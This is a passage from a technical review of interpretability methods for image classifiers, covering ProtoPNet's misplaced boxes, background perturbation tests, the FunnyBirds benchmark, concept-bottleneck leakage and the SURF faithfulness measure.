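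Training also replaces each prototype with the closest list of numbers from a training picture of the same species. The software can then show the new bird and the training bird side by side, each with a box around the matching part. To draw a box, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation and puts a rectangle around the highest values. These are the top 5% of pixels according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024), but the top 10% according to *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023).

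ProtoPNet does not use the box to calculate the score. Carmichael and colleagues observe that swapping the rows and columns of the last map would be enough to destroy the link between positions in the map and positions in the image. Because ProtoPNet takes the best match wherever it occurs, the swap would send the boxes to the wrong places without changing any similarity or logit. Ordinary networks do not scramble their maps like this, but nothing in the score calculation prevents it.

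Carmichael and colleagues also calculated receptive fields for the encoders in earlier prototype networks. In most of them, the average position in the last map can depend on the whole picture. VGG19 had the smallest average, about 70% of the picture. They ask whether it is fair to draw a box around 5% of the picture when the receptive field is this large. The box could still be roughly right, because the pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually matter most, but only an experiment can show how far off it is.

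### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues ran that experiment. For each test picture of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box in the usual way. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the similarity as much as possible. If the match depended only on the part in the box, these changes would not lower the similarity.

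They tested four prototype networks, all with a ResNet34 encoder, then repeated the test on versions trained to resist such changes. TesNet compares features by projecting them onto the prototypes instead of measuring distances, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree uses matches to route the picture through a decision tree. In the table, the box's shift is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes.

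| Network | Training | Fall in similarity | Shift of box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Repaired | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | Standard | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet | Repaired | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | Repaired | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
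| ProtoTree | Standard | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | Repaired | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

So the image outside the box affects the similarity score in all the standard networks. ProtoPNet's highest similarity score fell by almost a quarter although nothing in the box had changed, and on average 13.5 more prototypes of other species scored higher than the one being tested. On photographs of cars, the score fell by 28.4%. With a VGG16 encoder, the drop on birds was only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field.

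The search is for the worst case, though, and an ordinary change of background would probably do much less. The percentages are also hard to compare between networks. ProtoPNet's logarithm is steep for good matches, so if the squared distance doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the similarity falls by 17%. TesNet has no such logarithm. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's similarity function explains its good result, because the network stayed just as robust without its special training terms. The shift of the box and the loss of accuracy depend less on the similarity scale, and TesNet's lead is smaller on those measures.

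### When the enlarged map misses the bird

A box can also miss the pixels that matter most. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared the enlarged similarity map with two methods that work back through the network to the pixels. One is prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), from *This looks more like that* (2021). It starts with one prototype's similarity score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share.

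Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the picture, and recorded what fraction of the similarity remained on average. A score near 1 means that the deleted pixels hardly mattered. For test pictures and a ResNet50 encoder, the scores were:

| Network and pictures | Enlarged map | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
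| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the standard picture of a match was only marginally better than a random choice of pixels. On cropped photographs the difference was smaller, probably because the bird fills most of the frame, so any choice of pixels is likely to land on it.

Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of a highlighted patch overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, this happened for 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test pictures, so the network appeared to recognise birds largely by branches and sky. With PRP, a different method of drawing the patches for the same network, both figures fell to 0.5%. A developer who trusted the boxes from the enlarged maps might have spent weeks trying to remove a background bias that did not exist.

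Overlap with the bird is weak evidence by itself, for the reason Draelos and Carin give about trains and tracks, but PRP also did better on the deletion test, which makes the overlap somewhat more convincing here. PRP does not always do better, though. Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise, restored the original pixels in the order each method ranked them, and counted how many it took to recover the original similarity. With a ResNet18 encoder cut off after its second block, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels and the enlarged map needed 96.8%. With a ResNet50 cut off after its third block, PRP needed 100% and the enlarged map needed 97.8%.

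The deletion test also suggests how much of the picture a match uses. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet50 encoder, blacking out less than 2% of the pixels in a prototype's own training picture removed 80% of the similarity on average. ProtoTree, and ProtoPNet with VGG19, needed about 7% for the same drop. Xu-Darme and colleagues treat these figures as rough estimates of the size of the region that matters. If they are right, a small box can make sense even when the theoretical receptive field covers the whole picture, and the main fault is that the software draws the box in the wrong place. However, black patches are unusual inputs and may disturb a network more than losing the information under them would.

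### Wrong about the pixels, or wrong about the score?

The explanations for the masked VGG16 and ProtoPNet fail in different ways. When Grad-CAM puts heat on the masked rows, it misstates the score, because those positions of the last map added nothing to the logit. ProtoPNet's explanation gets the score right. When Sacha and colleagues changed the background, the prototype's similarity still entered the sum with exactly the weight the explanation gives it, and the logit fell accordingly. The picture was wrong because it showed the user a bird's head when the similarity also depended on the leaves behind it.

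An explanation can therefore be faithful about a unit's role and still misrepresent the unit itself. ProtoPNet is inherently interpretable only in the step from similarities to logits. The box comes from a separate drawing routine added afterwards, so it is a post-hoc explanation and needs the same tests as any other.

The box is meant to show which pixels the encoder used, but enlarging the last map produces it without examining the encoder. PRP at least passes relevance back through every layer.

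### A box in the right place around the wrong resemblance

A box implies that the part inside it looks like the prototype, which may be untrue even if the box is perfectly placed. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested that resemblance with two experiments on ProtoPNets trained on bird images.

In the first, they chose a picture in which the network correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They then added noise too faint for people to notice (at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255), tuned to lower the similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere. Afterwards the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. It still classified all the altered pictures correctly. The main text shows one example for each of three encoders and gives no overall success rate, so it shows that the failure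 is possible but not how easy it is to produce.

Unlike the earlier misplaced boxes, this one pointed at the right position, because the noise did make the features at the stomach resemble the stored head. The false assumption was that features close together inside the network come from image parts that look alike to people.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of adversarial noise. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their pictures with strong compression, which leaves faint blocky traces. Such a difference between species could easily arise when a dataset combines several sources. They trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture and tested them on the compressed species. In the examples they show, a compressed test picture matched its prototype well, but the similarity dropped sharply for the uncompressed original, which looks almost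 the same. Accuracy dropped as well, which suggests that the networks had learned to recognise those species partly by their compression traces.

A user would have seen a box around a wing next to a box around a similar wing, and would have had no reason to think of file formats. As with the red ball, the explanation gives a location and a resemblance but not the property that produced the match, which here is compression rather than colour. Compression traces are small-scale patterns that early layers can detect, so an explanation from those layers might have exposed them. Hoffmann and colleagues exposed them by editing the input, but they already knew about the traces because they had planted them.

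### Repairs that retrain the network

PRP improves the drawing without changing the network, whereas Sacha and colleagues change the network so that the usual drawing is more accurate. During training, each picture passes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's active region blanked out. A penalty rises with the difference between the two similarity maps. Half of the training pictures also have random rectangles replaced with grey or noise.

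For ProtoPNet, this cut the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. It helped ProtoPool very little. The random rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%, and the best version of TesNet used only the rectangles. The rectangles add almost nothing to the training time, while the second pass adds about 40%. However, the test and the repair use the same definition of what lies outside the box, so it would be useful to see whether the repaired networks also do better under PRP or a deletion test.

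In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) use a shallow feature map to guide the last one. A shallow map has small receptive fields, so each position reliably reflects what is at that place in the image. Their method calculates how similar each pair of positions is within each map, and penalises differences between the two sets of similarities. If the wing and the sky differ in the shallow map, the penalty pushes the last map to represent them differently too. With a ResNet34 encoder, this raised the agreement between the two maps from 12.4% to 70.8%.

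To see whether the prototypes improved, Huang and colleagues defined a consistency score, the share of prototypes that land on the same body part in at least 80% of a species' test pictures. The original ProtoPNet scored between 15.1% and 31.6% with five encoders, so most of its prototypes did not stand for any one part. With ResNet34, their full model reached 70.6%, against 15.1% for ProtoPNet. The alignment with shallow layers contributed only the last 3.1 points of this gain. The rest came from a different similarity function and other changes to the training and the final layer.

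The score is also circular. The body part a prototype has found is identified by centring a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak of the enlarged similarity map, which relies on the assumption in doubt. Carmichael and colleagues scored one VGG16-based network twice, using boxes of the same size placed in two ways. Consistency was 44.1% with the enlarged map and 69.5% with their own method. A low score may therefore reflect poorly placed boxes, poor prototypes or both.

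### Limiting what each position can depend on

In their network PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues cut the encoder off at an earlier layer, where each position depends on a smaller part of the picture. They compute exactly which pixels that part contains, and the explanation shows those pixels instead of an enlarged grid. The architecture guarantees that nothing outside this region affected the match, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

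The smaller the region, the lower the accuracy on birds:

| Encoder | Cut off after | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Pooling step 4 | 9.7% of the picture | 75.3% |
| VGG13 | Pooling step 5 | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | Pooling step 4 | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG16 | Pooling step 5 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | Pooling step 4 | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG19 | Pooling step 5 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
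| ResNeXt | Block 3 | 100% | 81.8% |

The score drops by 6.5 percentage points when the receptive field shrinks from the whole picture to about a tenth of it, although this comparison also switches to a different network. Within each VGG network, stopping one pooling step earlier lowers the score by about three points. Stopping earlier removes layers as well as shrinking the field, so the missing layers may cause some of that loss.

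For the small fields, this seems a reasonable tradeoff when a user needs to know for certain what a match was based on. The larger fields are harder to justify, because a region that covers half the picture excludes the other half but does not identify a body part, and at 100% the guarantee excludes nothing. PixPNet also does not show which pixels inside the region mattered or which of their features produced the match, so the compression problem remains.

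Vision transformers make the problem harder, because any position can use information from the whole picture from the first layer onwards. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two pictures for which ProtoPNet, with a transformer as its encoder, had its strongest matches mostly in the background. The version by Huang and colleagues pointed at the object more often, though several of its prototypes pointed at the same part. Two pictures and their activation heatmaps are not enough to tell whether these networks used the background or the maps were misplaced. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP instead of enlarged maps, because enlarging a map assumes that the encoder has preserved spatial information.

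A recent design brings the guarantee to transformers. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the classifier divides the object into parts and compares each part, and each pair of parts, with a stored prototype for every class. The contribution of part k to the logit of class c is

s × w(k) × (cosine similarity to the prototype − 1),

where s is a learned scale and w(k) is the share of the object that the part covers. The cosine is at most 1, so with a positive scale a perfect match contributes zero and every mismatch lowers the logit. The logit is the exact sum of these terms. The features in each term depend only on the image patches that the explanation assigns to it, so changes elsewhere cannot alter the match in the way Sacha and colleagues altered ProtoPNet's.

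The weight w(k) depends on the size of the whole object, so the guarantee holds only for a given division into parts. If a change in the background moved the bird's outline, the head's contribution could change even though its features had not.

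## Benchmarks of post-hoc explanations and of models built to be interpretable

A guarantee that comes from the architecture, like the one in *Keeping Parts Honest*, appeals to researchers who distrust explanations added after training. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on ProtoPNet, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) write in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that this side of the debate believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. If both beliefs are true, there is little reason to accept the risk of a black box in medicine or lending.

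Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that people can also explain black boxes, even if it is hard, and that constraining a model's architecture makes it less generally useful. Current practice favours post-hoc methods because companies mostly start from a ready-made network and think about explanations later, and they usually lack the staff to design an interpretable one.

Madsen and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations and models built to be interpretable both have a poor record. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc ways to rate the importance of each pixel or word, and others keep showing that the ratings are unfaithful. Methods that are all supposed to be faithful also disagree with one another. Their main example of built-in interpretability is attention, a step in some language models that computes a weighted sum. The weights are easy to read, but they apply to the outputs of a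 recurrent network that has already mixed information from different words, so a large weight at the fifth position does not necessarily mean that the fifth word mattered. ProtoPNet's boxes have the same weakness, because its readable last step depends on an encoder that nobody can read.

This is a position paper, and most of its examples are about language. But the prototype literature also contains claims that are too strong. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, claims that post-hoc methods never reach perfect faithfulness. They can reach it at the last feature map of a ResNet50, because the position scores add up exactly to the logit.

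### Removing parts from synthetic birds

A fair comparison needs a test that works for both kinds of explanation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built one from computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a neutral body with one of 4 beaks, 3 sets of eyes, 4 sets of feet, 9 tails and 6 sets of wings. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to serve as species. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary across the 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures.

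The software can redraw any bird without its beak, and the fall in the logit shows how much the network relied on the beak. Blacking out the beak in a photograph could change the logit simply because the network isn't used to such pictures. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by training on incomplete birds, so that a bird without a beak is not unusual for the network. They remove between zero and five parts in half of the training pictures, and they accept every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer.

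To put heatmaps and prototypes on the same scale, they convert every explanation into one importance value per body part. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the pixel values within that part. They then calculate three scores between 0 and 1.

Completeness combines four checks on the parts an explanation marks as important. These should include enough parts to identify the species and exclude parts the network ignores. Keeping only the marked parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. Contrastivity is tested with two other species, each sharing two parts with the bird in the picture. An explanation of the score for one of these species should favour the parts that belong to that species.

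Correctness compares the order of the parts by stated importance with their order by the actual fall in the logit:

correctness = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation.

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If an explanation swaps the two most important of the five parts and gets the rest right, the correlation is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

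Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the models built to be interpretable, BagNet scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately with a linear classifier, and a B-cos network forces its weights to align with its input. Among the post-hoc methods, integrated gradients accumulates gradients along a path from an empty image to the input, RISE hides random areas of the image and records the effect, and Chefer LRP passes relevance back through a vision transformer.

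| Method | Type | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Inherent | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer LRP | Post-hoc | Transformer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos | Inherent | ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | Post-hoc | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
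| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RISE | Post-hoc | ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

B-cos, an inherently interpretable model, scores highest, but two post-hoc methods are close behind. When Hesse and colleagues retrained some of the networks, the mean score changed by up to 0.039, so the difference between B-cos and integrated gradients is too small to matter. The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of method. Every post-hoc method they ran on both VGG16 and ResNet-50 scored higher on VGG16.

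The two Grad-CAM rows are the most relevant to explanations from the last feature map. In a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM recovers each position's contribution exactly, apart from the negative values it drops, but its correctness is 0.55, barely better than a random order. In a VGG16, where its formula can misstate the contributions, its correctness is 0.75. Being exact at the last map evidently did not make Grad-CAM accurate about the parts of the picture. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse heatmaps locate small parts poorly, which would fit the coarse grid of ResNet-50's last map.

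The benchmark removes one part at a time, which treats the parts as independent, although a network may respond to a beak and a tail in combination. Hesse and colleagues also warn against comparing different types of explanation too strictly, since there may be no single right way to turn a prototype into an importance value. The logit changes they measure do reflect every layer of the network, not just the head. However, the benchmark does not test which property of a part mattered, because it removes the whole beak and never changes only its colour.

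### An error in ProtoPNet's scores

ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24 for correctness, far below the methods in the table. This score corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations seemed to order the parts much worse than chance. Hesse and colleagues attributed the result to ProtoPNet's poor localisation and to similarities that make little sense to people.

The main cause was a mistake in the code. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) identified the mistake and recalculated the scores. They also replaced ProtoPNet's boxes with its similarity maps, because the benchmark evaluates most other methods on heatmaps. In one picture, the box for a single prototype covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, where the correct value was 0. The scores in the table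 are their corrected results, averaged with the benchmark's formula.

| ProtoPNet | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Error fixed, boxes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Error fixed, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The values 0.24 and 0.75 add up to almost 1, as they would if the faulty code had reversed the order of the parts. With similarity maps, ProtoPNet has higher correctness than any combination in the original study, where the best value was 0.79, but its contrastivity is still low.

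*SIC* (2025) introduces a classifier that explains its decisions with similar stored examples, and reports 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for correctness and 0.95 for contrastivity. Its comparison table still uses ProtoPNet's old correctness score of 0.24, which makes SIC appear far ahead, although ProtoPNet's corrected score is slightly better than SIC's.

Researchers have used the benchmark to test both models built to be interpretable and post-hoc explanations. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds self-explaining classifiers from large pretrained vision models, uses it instead of photographs of real birds because those lack precise outlines of the body parts. *InfoDisent* (2024) reports that its method is among the best for transformers. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same protocol to test a new variant of integrated gradients, a post-hoc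 method.

Hesse and colleagues also checked whether ProtoPNet's matches would make sense to a person. Of 1,000 patches in test pictures, only 510 overlapped the same kind of body part as the prototype they were matched to. Some of the mismatches may come from misplaced boxes, because ProtoPNet's boxes often miss the pixels that matter.

### Information that slips through a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model, which needs no boxes, computes the class only from named concepts. This should make its explanations hard to misread, but the values that pass through the bottleneck are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than the concepts' names suggest.

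Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wing". Both birds have black wings, so the concept should be useless. But if developers train the whole model at once, training also rewards the encoder for helping the final layer. The encoder can help by giving crows a score of 0.97 and ravens 0.93. Both scores correctly indicate a black wing, but the final layer can learn to label anything below 0.95 a raven. A user would see "black wing: present" for both birds and could not find out what separated them.

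Researchers call this leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that the concept scores in their experiments carried information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies did not fully remove it. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar failure in a related design, in which one network selects the important parts of an input and a second predicts from them. When developers train the two together, the first often learns to encode the answer in its choice of parts. Training them separately can prevent this.

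Even with leakage, the final layer uses the concept scores with the weights it shows, so an explanation can describe the head exactly and still give a false reason for the decision. Tests that compare only the head's output with the explanation cannot detect this problem, but a test that changes the picture might. If changing only the beak alters the score for "black wing", that score depends on something other than the wing.

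### Three prototype networks on 22 measures

Prototype networks show training pictures in place of names, so the viewer has to work out what each prototype stands for. Elhadri and colleagues point out that the viewer cannot tell from a match whether colour, shape or texture produced it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, by Schlinge and colleagues, examines the prototypes of three networks with 22 measures, 13 of them new. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet with ResNet50 encoders on four image datasets. PIPNet treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. It makes the channels compete at every position and allows only positive weights in the final layer.

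On photographs of 200 bird species, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active in an average picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is above a tenth of the highest similarity in the picture. ProtoPNet is easier to read than one would expect from its 1,348 active prototypes, because most of them have no influence on a given species. In its final layer, 99.3% of the weights are zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species, about the same number as in PIPNet.

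ProtoPNet did much worse when it had to predict 49 visible attributes of animals. Only 18.3% of its weights were zero in that task, so each attribute's logit was a sum of about 400 terms. That sum is still an exact explanation of the logit, but hardly anyone could follow it.

Few prototypes represented a single body part. A prototype could look like one clear concept in one picture, but it usually covered several across the test set. PIPNet did slightly better than the others. Schlinge and colleagues also slightly changed brightness, contrast, colour, noise, compression and sharpness, all at once, and measured how much the matches changed. PIPNet was the most stable. Partly from these results, they conclude that ProtoPNet had mainly learned low-level image characteristics instead of body parts.

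If that is right, it supports the complaint by Wang and colleagues about explanations from the last feature map. A prototype from that map may be illustrated with a picture of a wing but represent a colour. The evidence is indirect, though, because Schlinge and colleagues infer what the prototypes encode from their stability and distinctness. Accuracy in their experiments was also 5 to 10% below the original reports for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and about 8% below for PIPNet, which they trained with a coarser feature map than the original. Better-trained versions might have cleaner prototypes.

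### Concept deletion and its critics

For ordinary networks, the concepts come from a post-hoc method and may not account for the score at all. Testers usually check this with concept deletion, removing concepts in order of stated importance and taking a steep fall in the score as a sign of faithfulness.

Kumar and Ahuja reviewed such tests and found that nearly every new concept method came with its own version. The test for ACE painted a concept's pixels grey, the one for MCD replaced them with plausible image content, and the one for HU-MCD masked them. The test for CDISCO set the related weights inside the network to zero. The test for CRAFT set the concept's strength in the feature map to zero, rebuilt the features from the remaining concepts and recalculated the logit.

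Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests like these altogether, for two reasons. The first is that a concept cannot be deleted cleanly. Suppose that "fur" is the direction (1, 0), "ears" is the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8), and a picture contains one unit of each. Its features are then (1.6, 0.8). Setting the fur concept to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still points partly in the fur direction. The second is that deletion can produce inputs or features that never occur with real pictures. A non-linear network may behave unpredictably on these, so the fall in its score may have little to do with the concept. Researchers have built models whose behaviour on unrealistic inputs hides their reliance on undesirable features.

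The objection about unrealistic inputs is strong for pixels, weights inside the network and earlier layers. It is weaker at the last feature map, where Kumar and Ahuja themselves work, because a linear layer behaves predictably on any input. Deleting a concept there lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, even if the remaining features are unrealistic. The objection about overlapping concepts still applies at the last map, because the result depends on which concept is assigned the direction they share.

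Another reply is to train the network on inputs like those in the test. Hesse and colleagues did this with their incomplete birds. Madsen and colleagues recommend it more generally and cite language models that were trained on partly erased text, so that text erased later resembled their training data. This required no change of architecture. But it helps only with networks trained this way. A company with a finished classifier would have to retrain it, and would then be testing a different network.

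### Rebuilding the scores from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, called SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), removes nothing. It takes the numbers in the explanation and tries to rebuild the network's scores from them:

rebuilt score(c) = sum over concepts k of importance(c, k) × strength(c, k).

The strength is how much of concept k the method finds in the picture's averaged features. If a class has two concepts with importances 2 and 0.5 and strengths 3 and 4, the rebuilt score is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. The formula adds no adjustable constants. Kumar and Ahuja kept it simple because it represents the sum users would have to do in their heads to get from the explanation to the prediction. They argue that if reaching the right score takes a complicated calculation, the explanation has not made the network easier to understand.

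They measure the error in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between real and rebuilt logits over all classes. For the probability error, they convert both sets of logits into probabilities and halve the sum of the absolute differences. If the real probabilities of three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rebuilt ones are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences add up to 0.4 and the error is 0.2, which means that a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. The two measures complement each other, because logit errors are hard to judge without a fixed scale and probabilities can hide large errors in all the classes that the network considers unlikely.

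Two earlier measures also use surrogates. ICE-Eval, from the work on the concept method ICE, rebuilds the features from the concepts and passes them through the network's own head. C-SHAP-Eval, which belongs to the method ConceptSHAP (C-SHAP), does the same but trains a neural network with about a million parameters to rebuild the features. Neither measure uses the importance values that the explanation gives to users. Both judge success only by the predicted or correct class, while SURF counts errors in all classes.

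### Testing the measures with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on artificial ones. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs in 101 classes. Their perfect explanation has one concept per class. Each concept has the direction of the class weights w(c), and its importance is the length of w(c), so the directions and importances together reproduce the linear layer. They then made the explanation worse, first by replacing the importances with random numbers and then by also randomising the directions. The error given by a sound measure should rise at each step.

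The table gives the share of pictures for which the rebuilt scores and the network give the same top class, and then the probability error. For C-SHAP-Eval, Kumar and Ahuja trained the small network with either the usual cross-entropy loss for classification or a loss on the logits.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Eval | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
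| C-SHAP-Eval, cross-entropy | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| C-SHAP-Eval, logit loss | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE-Eval reports 100% agreement even with random importances because its surrogate does not use them. The order in which an explanation ranks the concepts therefore does not affect the result, though ICE-Eval may still be useful for checking whether the concepts preserve the information in the features.

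The cross-entropy version of C-SHAP-Eval scores a meaningless explanation above a perfect one, with 97.6% agreement for the first and 9.0% for the second. In the fully random case, its rebuilt logits were off by 168 on average, although it usually picked the right class. Kumar and Ahuja do not isolate the cause, but a surrogate with a million trained parameters can produce good predictions that do not depend on the quality of the explanation.

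The results for SURF also show why agreement on the top class is a poor measure. Agreement was still 97.5% with random importances, even though the probability error rose to 0.862.

In this check, SURF was certain to give the perfect explanation an error of zero, because its formula has the same form as the linear layer that serves as that explanation. Its response to the random importances is more informative, since no other measure in the comparison detected them. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful to people. The perfect explanation here amounts to telling a user that the picture is a dog because it contains a lot of the dog direction. Kumar and Ahuja accept this limitation and recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of whether people understand the concepts.

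### Results for seven concept methods

Kumar and Ahuja used the measure to test seven methods that discover concepts automatically. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation, and CDISCO uses a related factorisation that allows negative values. C-SHAP learns one set of concepts for all classes. MCD describes each concept by a group of directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds a tool that segments images. The seventh method is a sparse autoencoder. They allowed each method five concepts per class.

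The first three columns are for the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101. The others are for a MobileNetV2 that predicts facial attributes from photographs and for a vision transformer that estimates a person's age.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Attribute accuracy | Age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% | – |
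| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% | – |
| C-SHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% | – |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% | 3.67 |

Even the best method put almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Fully random explanations had a logit error of 3.17 on the same network, and CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and C-SHAP all had slightly higher errors. For age estimation, the sparse autoencoder's rebuilt estimate differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, which is large compared with the network's own average error of 5.14 years.

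The ranking changed somewhat with the network. On a VGG11, the sparse autoencoder still had the smallest logit error, at 0.47, but its probability error rose to 0.567 and it matched the network's top class for only 62.4% of pictures. On an InceptionV3, the corresponding figures were 0.35, 0.226 and 72.0%. No method had both errors close to zero on any of the networks.

Adding concepts did not reliably help. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and C-SHAP improved very little or got worse, and the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both had few concepts, but less faithful when both had many. HU-MCD's inventors had reported that it was more faithful than MCD, based on a deletion test.

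Kumar and Ahuja attribute the errors partly to the way most methods find their concepts. ICE, for example, derives the concepts for "piano" only from pictures that the network classifies as pianos. SURF then uses the same concepts to rebuild the piano score of a picture of a crab, which they fit poorly. This problem matters less to someone who only wants to know why the network recognised a piano.

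Part of the error may also come from a mismatch of units. ICE measures importance with TCAV scores, which are shares of pictures, and CRAFT measures how sensitive the output is to each concept. Neither number was meant to be multiplied by a concept's strength to give a logit. Kumar and Ahuja's importance for MCD and HU-MCD, the product of the class weights and the concept direction, can be used this way, which probably gave both methods an advantage. The criticism of ICE and CRAFT is still partly valid, since users see the importance values and are likely to read them as contributions.

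Correcting the units would be easy at a linear head. If the importance of each concept is w(c) · v(k), where v(k) is the concept's direction, and the method rebuilds the features as a weighted sum of concepts, then SURF's formula gives the same score as passing the rebuilt features through the head. The only remaining error is what the concepts fail to capture, which can be substantial, as it was for the matrix factorisations that Fel and colleagues tested. The benchmark therefore shows that people should not assume the concepts and importances in current explanations add up to the score, but some of the methods might do much better with different importances. The benchmark also covers only the last layer, because SURF needs a linear path from the concepts to the score.

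### What "faithful by construction" covers

Kumar and Ahuja write that a model with a built-in explanation does not need faithfulness checks. This is true of the last step of a ProtoPNet, which uses the same similarities and weights as its explanation, but only if the explanation includes every term. Users usually see only a few. Someone who sees the five strongest of 14 prototypes has a partial explanation, and with 400 terms per logit, the missing terms could easily decide the outcome.

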